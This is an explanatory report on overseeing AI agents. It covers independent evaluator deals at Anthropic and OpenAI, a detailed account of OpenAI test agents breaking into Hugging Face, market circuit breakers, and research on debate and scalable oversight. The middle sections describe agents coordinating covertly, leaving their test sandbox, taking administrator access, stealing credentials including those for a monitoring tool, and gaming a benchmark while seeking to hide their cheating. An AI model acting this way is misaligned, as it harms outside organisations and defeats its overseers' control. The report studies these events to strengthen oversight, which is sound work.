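On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would give outsiders similar access. Both companies came to adopt employee-like access as the standard for these embedded evaluators.

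The pledges also covered publication. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters report, quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible, at least with some evaluators.

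Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The companies feared evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Their concern has some basis. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public AI models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

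Barring evaluators from working at two companies at once would still be harmful if it applied to whole organisations, because so few organisations can do this work. METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. Having an employee watch every meeting would also make it harder for other employees to speak candidly. On 14 October METR made its own proposals, including private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

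### What each company granted

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It is creating three tiers of access, with METR alone in the highest. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

| Arrangement | Team and length | What the reviewers see | Contact with staff | Who pays | Redaction and publication |
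|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio and others) | Unclear | Material for a narrow investigation | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic, second tier | Unclear | More than in the first tier | Unclear | Unclear | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and evaluators may object publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Six people; length unclear | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | METR | Similar to the second tier, with narrowly defined redactions |
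| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people for four months | Selected models, code, training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour | Only employees OpenAI has authorised; Apollo may suggest others | Unclear | Two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence |
| OpenAI and METR | Unclear | Versions of the model, training records and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Unclear | METR takes no payment | Unclear |
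| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | Selected models, alignment tests and their results, and safety case documents | Researchers who can provide context | Unclear | No public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Unclear | The internal workings of models in training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Unclear | Findings go mainly to OpenAI; Goodfire also publishes some |

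METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to the pledge. The six METR researchers have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish about the company's risks, incidents and practices. METR can also say publicly when it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture (their basic design) as still off limits to METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* instead describes all three as material Anthropic may remove from METR's reports. If UA.News is right, METR might be able to study a model's design but not describe it, which would be a much smaller restriction.

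The restriction on architecture could matter a good deal. One item on METR's 2025 checklist was whether a model did especially large amounts of computation between the pieces of reasoning it wrote down, because overseers can't read that computation. The answer depends partly on the architecture, and OpenAI's staff were arguing about a design change of this sort in the autumn of 2026. Reviewers who can't examine the architecture have to rely on what the company tells them about it.

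Anthropic's lowest tier doesn't meet the September pledge. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it keeps this right over new evaluators while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. This is a fair reason to check a new evaluator's report, but the rights to redact secrets and comment on mistakes would be enough for that. Anthropic has also said it will consider giving SecureBio more access after this review. SecureBio therefore has a reason to please the company it is reviewing, even if nobody at Anthropic intends to take advantage of it.

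OpenAI promised evaluators "deep access", which would include source code, training data and discussions with engineers where an assessment needs them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. However, the individual agreements give them much less access than an employee has. The evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack conversations, according to thezvi. None of the four projects covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which Amodei and Altman's pledge was meant to let outsiders check.

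METR proposed to OpenAI a broad survey of misbehaviour, including an analysis of internal incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. The first phase of their agreement instead covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had outlined. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called the scope extremely narrow. METR and OpenAI have tentatively agreed on a broader assessment of monitoring but have not settled what it will include.

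A narrow question does have some advantages. Within the chosen run, METR may set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. Apollo will examine four specific claims:

- Training didn't give models a reason to subvert their safeguards.
- Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Overseers could detect the reasoning behind it.

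Six people can make real progress on four claims in four months, and they may reach firmer conclusions than a team given a laptop and a desk but no specific question to investigate. However, the most worrying evidence may lie outside the claims, models or dates that OpenAI agreed to.

The approved list of employees is harder to defend. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may speak only to people OpenAI has selected. A manager could leave out an engineer who has been complaining about a monitoring failure without breaking any promise to provide data. Employees on the list may also be guarded, because they have seen OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers, one of whom says he was dismissed over his communications with METR. Anthropic's open call for volunteers in 2025 was a better method, even though METR completed only one interview.

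OpenAI has given Apollo some protection by agreeing not to withhold or redact material merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A reader might then see a conclusion with a warning that the evidence for it is missing.

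OpenAI says it wrote its rules with the assessors' help and that they balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It calls these agreements a first phase, and Apollo calls its own project an ambitious first step towards broader rights. thezvi welcomes the choice of partners and values the work, but objects that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the White House accord and not Altman's stronger pledge. That criticism seems fair. OpenAI can reasonably start with pilots, but it hasn't given these evaluators the access Altman promised.

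### Money and other ties

Anthropic already had a large business relationship with its first embedded evaluator. On 18 September, Anthropic announced that Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would test its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic's promise of access "comparable to an employee's", although the details were still undecided. By mid-October, Anthropic described all its partnerships except METR's as early-stage, with more limited access.

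Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. The two companies had agreed in December 2025 to sell Anthropic's products together. Anthropic (2025) said then that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude and that Accenture would set up a business group around it. If Faculty, which Accenture owns, found a serious fault in Claude, the finding could hurt Accenture's sales.

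On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter, which later had more than 200 signatories, on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". One of their conditions was that an evaluator shouldn't have other significant commercial business with a frontier developer. Accenture clearly fails that condition. Anthropic's own, looser requirement concerns whether an evaluator holds shares in the company or depends on it. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but its division that sells Claude might still want a favourable report.

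Anthropic defends paying Accenture directly by saying that the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It also argues that Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice, and says it will use other evaluators as well. These are decent reasons to employ Accenture as a tester, but less convincing reasons to treat it as an independent judge while Anthropic pays it and a shared fund doesn't yet exist.

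Goodfire's position at OpenAI raises a similar question. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire apparently turned the idea down. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi compares the arrangement to ordinary contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count for much as independent review.

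METR has fewer financial conflicts of interest, since it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. But critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The May review is some evidence against favouritism, since METR publicly told Anthropic that its argument didn't hold up. METR's need for access is probably a more serious problem, and donations can't solve it.

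### Six people for a whole company

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case, because big banks get teams of examiners who rotate and follow decades of established practice, whereas METR has six people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that employee-level access brings as much reading as an employee has, and that a small team will spend most of its time keeping up with documents while some risks go unexamined. John Strand, who owns another security firm, was far more enthusiastic and said companies rarely grant such access voluntarily.

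As Krell says, six people can't audit all of Anthropic, but they can look into matters the company hasn't chosen to write about, which METR couldn't easily do when it was reviewing Anthropic's reports. Anthropic's answer to the shortage is to use several evaluators at once, and it is talking to more organisations, including Hugging Face. That would help most if some of them had the same access and publication rights as METR. For now, METR will have to decide which parts of the company to leave unchecked, or use AI to read much of the evidence.

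## Observations of AI agents acting faster than people respond

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used AI to read most of the evidence for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, their study of the Hugging Face break-in. They worked from about 1,300 records of what individual agents thought and did during the week of the attack. Many of these records were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes). If the average was one million tokens, which is probably too low, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

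OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since May and had weeks to act on them, so the agents' speed alone does not explain why no one stopped them.

### The decisions, from May to July

Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds the June training run, which OpenAI mentioned in a talk at a security conference.

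| Date in 2026 | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw unauthorised internet access | OpenAI reports no halt, and on 11 June began training a new, "highly persistent" model |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking test | They advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After a crash, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and paused some tests |
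| 7 July | OpenAI had closed the flaw that the agents used | It restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder | It cut off the intruder's access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | Another alert reached OpenAI's staff | They began stopping the test five and a half hours later |
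| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files | It warned Hugging Face, and realised that its own agents were probably the attackers |

OpenAI made the connection almost by chance. It told Hugging Face about the stolen credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

A sensible person might have given the advice of 27 June, though it looks terrible now. The test, ExploitGym, asks agents to find and exploit flaws in software, so suspicious traffic from it may have looked like the test working as intended. OpenAI hasn't published the on-call staff's reasons. But the staff had already found that agents meant to work alone were leaving one another messages and using a shared service to reach other parts of the network, neither of which the test required.

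On 5 and 6 July, almost six weeks after a team at OpenAI saw the message board, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't know it existed or why it mattered. Different people at the company seem to have each known some of the important facts without anyone putting them together.

The restart on 7 July was probably the worst decision. By then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its systems. It repaired that system and resumed testing within two days, with the same kind of agents and the same tasks. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The earliest run that Wijk and colleagues saw after the restart began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents had reached the internet again by 00:06 the next day.

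According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of this part of the account. OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation, which left out the company's handling of the incident and almost everything before July. California's lawsuit may eventually make the alerts and messages public.

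### One action every 22 seconds

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, dating from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to the company timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). That is an average of one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days. A person who spent a minute reading each action would need about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks.

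The pace varied a lot. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals, which readers can use to work out how many people would have been needed to keep up.

| Day | Recovered actions | Average gap | People reading at any moment, at a minute per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21 seconds | 2.9 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 76 seconds | 0.8 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 11 seconds | 5.3 |
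| 12 July | 3,892 | 22 seconds | 2.7 |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 45 seconds | 1.3 |

A large company could afford six people reading around the clock, but they would have had difficulty knowing what to read. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face could put together an orderly log only afterwards, partly from records it retrieved while fighting off the intruders.

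The log also leaves out much of what the agents did. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly one every six seconds.

The pace came from the number of agents and how quickly they shared discoveries, so no single agent had to be especially quick. If all 700 attackers were active on 11 July, the recovered actions come to only about 11 each. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a universal method of cheating on the test.

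The agents also changed direction quickly. Early on 11 July, one of them found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack at that point, and more than 90% were later that day. An overseer who received a summary every morning would have read about a few agents looking for information, and by the afternoon hundreds would have been attacking another company.

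### Which delays mattered

In terms of the delay model, OpenAI spent most of the time it lost in May and June deciding what to do. The break-in came two weeks after responders advised against stopping the test. If the agents had worked at a tenth of the speed, the attack might have come later, but the responders would have seen the same alert and might well have given the same advice.

Gaps in monitoring also contributed. OpenAI had software that read its agents' written reasoning, but had mainly used it on internal coding work rather than on research tests like these. The company says its present system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI did this check itself, already knowing what to look for. People received the alert on 27 June and let the test continue, so a page might not have stopped it either.

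The agents' speed mattered much more once the attack had begun. They got their first confidential data out of Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July and were running their own commands on its servers by 16:07. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of its computers. This happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face cut them off on the Monday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this didn't always happen before.

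At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' software had identified as the main organisers. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended them, but don't know what it was. The worst of the attack was over by Monday, although nobody had decided to end it. Without that luck, Hugging Face might have faced the full attack for another day and a half.

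The clearest case of agents acting faster than people responded occurred inside OpenAI on 19 July. A security tool raised an alert at 12:03. By 14:43 the agents had read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. Staff did not begin stopping the test until 17:37, which gave the agents a chance to interfere with the monitoring.

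OpenAI has since begun paging staff at any hour for the most serious alerts, and it expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under this rule, even if the page had taken half an hour to arrive, the pause would have come at about 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets. Staff also now need a good reason to let a test continue, rather than a good reason to stop it, as they did in June.

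OpenAI took longer to stop all work involving this family of models than to decide to stop it. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all of this work, then found another version and shut that down on 29 July. It is still building tools that would let staff halt every test of a given type at once.

Other companies' safety measures also delayed Hugging Face's response to the attack. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the attack log, but the commercial models it tried first refused, because the log was full of real attack code and their safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. It switched to a model that anyone can download and run, and says it then did in hours what would usually take days.

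Even a fast analysis can get the motive wrong. Hugging Face believed the agents had come to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Many agents already had a way to produce the right answers and were looking for a way to hide their cheating from a check that OpenAI wasn't running.

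### Ordinary work at the developers

The attack was unusual, but AI companies now routinely run more agents than their staff can watch. Most of the evidence for this comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the developers. That may be true, but it leaves outsiders relying on firms that benefit from appearing to be far ahead.

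OpenAI says its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. By its own measurements, it now has a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its products and systems. In September, it reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and people still supervised that work.

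Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. METR (2026) used standard economic models to estimate that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's output, assuming the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Research output need not rise eightfold, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. METR's calculation relies on Anthropic's figure and doesn't confirm it.

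Reviewers have to deal with the extra code even if the gain in research is small. A reviewer who once had eight minutes for each change would now have one, unless the company hired more reviewers, let changes wait or had AI check them. According to The Decoder, human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

Watching the agents directly isn't much easier. With 10,000 running at once, a person who looked at each for ten seconds would need almost 28 hours to see them all.

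### Approving what an agent does

Individual programmers face a smaller version of this problem. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code normally asks for permission before it changes a file or runs a command. The user can approve or refuse each request, or tell the agent to stop asking. Anthropic said in 2026 that users approve about 93% of these requests.

The 93% approval rate doesn't show whether users are paying attention, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. It would be more useful to know how often users approve harmful requests, and researchers would probably have to plant some to measure this.

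Anthropic also studied millions of interactions with its agents. On one measure, nearly half involved software engineering. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the agents are becoming more autonomous. New users of Claude Code let it act without asking at all in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

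People therefore seem to move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. The users who stay may also have been more trusting from the start, which would explain part of the pattern. Supervising this way is reasonable when an agent is editing a draft, because the user can undo a mistake. It's riskier when the agent can delete a database before anyone interrupts.

Anthropic found that the more a worker understands about a task, the more good work the agent can do. Workers who understand the task well may also be better at catching the agent's mistakes, but the amount of good work doesn't measure that directly.

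Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions, or assume all is well when it gives no alert, without enough checking. In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer that alerted them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to alert them to certain events, students responded correctly to only 59% of those events, compared with 97% among students without the computer. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though reliable gauges in front of them showed that it was wrong.

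Wrong suggestions from an AI system mislead experts too, though less often. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists got about 80% right when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to about 46%.

Neither experiment involved an agent asking permission to run a command, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for programmers. But it seems unlikely to disappear when people approve dozens of requests a day and almost all of them are fine.

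At OpenAI on 27 June, a machine raised the alarm and people discounted it, which is closer to the opposite of automation bias. People who see many false alarms often learn to ignore alarms, so a company that responded to the Hugging Face attack by sending its staff far more alerts could make this problem worse.

### How markets stop themselves

Stock and futures exchanges had to deal with machine speed long before AI companies did. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of their losses in about half an hour.

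US regulators traced the crash to an already nervous market and a program selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The program set its selling pace by how much others were trading, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster, and buyers disappeared.

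At 2:45 p.m. New York time, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in those futures for five seconds. They were following a rule, written in advance, that required a pause when the next trades would move the price too far. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. Buyers might have come back without the pause, but the timing makes it likely that the pause helped.

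It helped that the exchange could see every order for those futures, already had a rule and a working switch, and did not need a person to agree that there was a crisis. A mistaken pause would have lasted only five seconds, so the exchange could set a sensitive trigger.

But the pause covered only the futures, and many individual shares kept falling, with some selling for a cent. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in certain shares, but orders could go to exchanges that hadn't. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, and regulators introduced pauses that apply to a share on every exchange at once. An AI company could face the same problem if it stopped one group of agents while another group kept the same access.

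On 1 August 2012, old code at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, began sending millions of unwanted orders. The firm had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers, and the old code was running on the eighth. Knight lost some $460 million in about 45 minutes. It had no automatic halt that worked, and pauses triggered by price changes didn't stop the losses because the prices of most of the shares it was trading didn't move sharply enough.

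Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The firm built up positions worth more than $6.6 billion, at an average pace that would have passed the limit in about a second.

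This case is more like what happened at OpenAI in June than the Flash Crash is. Both companies were warned in time, but neither had a rule requiring a stop in response to the warning.

A badly chosen rule can also do damage. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes after the market fell 5%, and for the rest of the day after it fell 7%. Both halts took effect on the first day of trading and again three days later, when the market closed after less than half an hour. Many observers thought that traders had rushed to sell before the second halt could stop them from selling. The authorities suspended the rule that week.

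### Why AI research has fewer clear triggers

An exchange can halt trading based on the price, a single number that everyone can see. A very sudden fall justifies a pause whatever caused it. AI research has no equivalent number. A burst of activity might mean that agents are attacking another company, or that a researcher has started a large experiment. In a hacking test, even an attempted break-in may be what the researcher asked for.

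False alarms are also more disruptive. A five-second pause hardly matters to most investors, but stopping a large training run can waste expensive computing time and delay a product. With many agents, even a very accurate alarm will often go off falsely. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 agents each cause one false alarm every 1,000 hours, which makes ten an hour in total. If every alarm stopped all the agents, they would get almost nothing done. If each alarm stopped only the agent concerned and took half an hour to investigate, five people would have to be on duty at all times.

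An exchange can cancel a bad trade, but Hugging Face can't take back information an attacker has already read. AI companies therefore need triggers that activate before damage occurs.

Some early triggers for stopping a test are fairly clear. If a test should have no internet access, any connection to the internet is a reason to stop it, whatever the agent was trying to do. The same applies if agents that should be working separately exchange messages, or if an agent gives itself an administrator's powers. OpenAI's agents did all of these things before the attack. Rules like these would still depend on sensors that agents couldn't reach, and would miss misbehaviour within the permitted boundaries.

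OpenAI seems to be moving in this direction. In August it said it was drawing up severity-based triggers for behaviour such as attempts to get around a boundary or coordination between separate runs. It was also working on a system that would end a test if the people it paged didn't respond quickly. That system would be the closest equivalent to the Chicago exchange's pause, because it would work without a human response.

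Restarting AI agents should work differently from restarting trading, though. The exchange could let trading resume after five seconds because the pause gave new buyers time to arrive and correct the price. A pause does not correct an agent that is looking for a way out of its test. OpenAI's tests were off for about two days in July, and agents were back on the internet within hours of the restart.

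## Experiments with AI systems that oversee other AI systems

A fixed rule can end a test when an agent connects to the internet, but it can't detect whether an agent has falsified an experiment while staying within its permissions. That requires reading the agent's work, and developers' agents already produce far more than their staff can read. Most proposals therefore give the bulk of the reading to an automated overseer, usually another AI model.

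### Four layers and a day's alarms

The proposals differ in detail, but most share a design with four layers:

1. Fixed rules block some actions outright, whatever the agent's reason for them.
2. An automated overseer reads the rest and flags anything suspicious.
3. People examine the flagged actions and a random sample of the others.
4. Outsiders audit the whole arrangement.

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues, partly on economic grounds, that each change must take less effort to check as the number of changes grows, or busy staff will skip the checks. It therefore proposes that machines do every check they can do mechanically, while people keep the final say on important decisions, which are rare.

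Rahul Chandel, a software engineer, makes a similar case in *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM. His team worked on a messaging platform that delivered two million notices and alerts a second in 47 markets, and each new algorithm set off weeks of legal and compliance reviews. He proposes writing the rules into the software, logging every decision and keeping a switch that lets people stop the system. Chandel mainly has routine matters such as fraud detection in mind. Unlike a rule against sending certain data abroad, which is easy to turn into code, a rule against sabotaging research requires judgement, so the design needs an overseer that can read.

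A hypothetical example shows how much work people could have reviewing an AI overseer's alarms. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day that the fixed rules allow, and 100 of them are harmful. The overseer misses 10% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, so it raises 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. If each alarm takes a person five minutes to review, the company needs about 105 people working eight-hour days, and about one in every 112 alarms they review will be real.

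| Overseer | Alarms a day | Share that are real | People needed | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 1% of harmless actions, misses 10% of harmful ones | 10,089 | 0.9% | 105 | 10 |
| The same overseer on a less sensitive setting: flags 0.1%, misses 30% | 1,070 | 7% | 11 | 30 |
| A better overseer: flags 0.1%, misses 10% | 1,090 | 8% | 11 | 10 |
| The original overseer, plus another that dismisses 95% of false alarms and 5% of real ones | 585 | 15% | 6 | 14 or 15 |

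A company with too many alarms can easily switch to the less sensitive setting, which cuts the work of checking them by almost 90% but triples the number of harmful actions missed. Adding a second overseer is more attractive, but it reads only what the first one flagged, so it cannot catch the ten harmful actions that the first one missed.

Random samples won't find many of them either. If people also read 1,000 unflagged actions a day, which would take another ten staff, they would find a missed one about every 99 days. Sampling is useful for finding common faults in the overseer, such as a failure to understand a new tool, but not rare ones.

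Staff soon notice an overseer's false alarms because they have to deal with them, but they may never find out what it missed. The most useful experiments are therefore ones where the researchers already know the right answer and can count the overseer's mistakes.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to keep working when an AI system becomes more capable than the person or model checking it. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed one such method, debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. They hoped it would be easier to expose a lie than to defend one, so the judge could reach the right answer without being able to work it out alone.

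Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and the judge couldn't. Each question had two possible answers, and the debaters argued for three rounds, using a tool that checked whether quotations came from the text. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser who argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

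| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 48% correct | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |

The judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. When there was only a single adviser, the judges became less accurate as it became more persuasive, because there was no opponent to contradict a persuasive lie.

These are strong results, but the judges were weak only because they hadn't seen the story. An overseer reading an agent's records can usually see the text, and the difficulty is understanding it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) came closer to that situation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge that could see everything decided whether the solution was right.

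Debate helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, where judges accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right ones about as often as before. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judges became less likely to check the solution themselves once they had a critic's opinion to summarise. One critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

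A developer could also use debate during training. AI judges already reward models for good answers, but a model can learn to earn rewards from its judge without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. The model reached 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it using the correct answers.

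Accuracy didn't fall after the two-point gain, which matters more than the gain itself because in real work nobody has an answer sheet to show when to stop training. In early experiments, however, the critic learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long answers by writing longer and longer criticisms, and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, but the limit could prevent the critic from explaining a complicated fault.

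The newest results are less encouraging about AI judges than about human ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on ten unfamiliar scientific subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). They had about half the judges start with a false belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while questioning a single adviser didn't help. Even 58% is a poor score for an overseer, since random guessing would score 50%.

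The effect of debate on AI judges varied by model. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit for people carried over to related questions, but their p-value for this was 1.0, so the data give no real evidence of it.

When AI systems act faster than people can decide, the judge in a debate would usually have to be an AI model, and the evidence for debate is weaker with AI judges. Debate seems better suited to the hard cases that reach people. A company could attach one short critique of the overseer's account to each serious alarm, which would give the person handling the alarm some reason to doubt that account.

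### When the system outgrows its overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap in capability widens. They had models of different strengths play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent who tries to defeat it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the overseer's chance of winning is

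1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

where the gap is the opponent's rating minus the overseer's. At a gap of 400 points, the overseer wins one game in 11.

A model's general ability is a poor guide to its skill at a particular game, so Engels and colleagues also measured how fast each side's skill rose with general ability. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability.

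| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the side with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest only because a judge who guesses will be right half the time, so an overseer that is right 51.7% of the time contributes almost nothing.

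Overseers fell behind at different rates in different games. In debate, more capable judges performed better, while more capable debaters gained almost no advantage. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the opponent more than the overseer. A company might therefore be able to choose forms of oversight in which a moderately capable overseer stays effective for longer.

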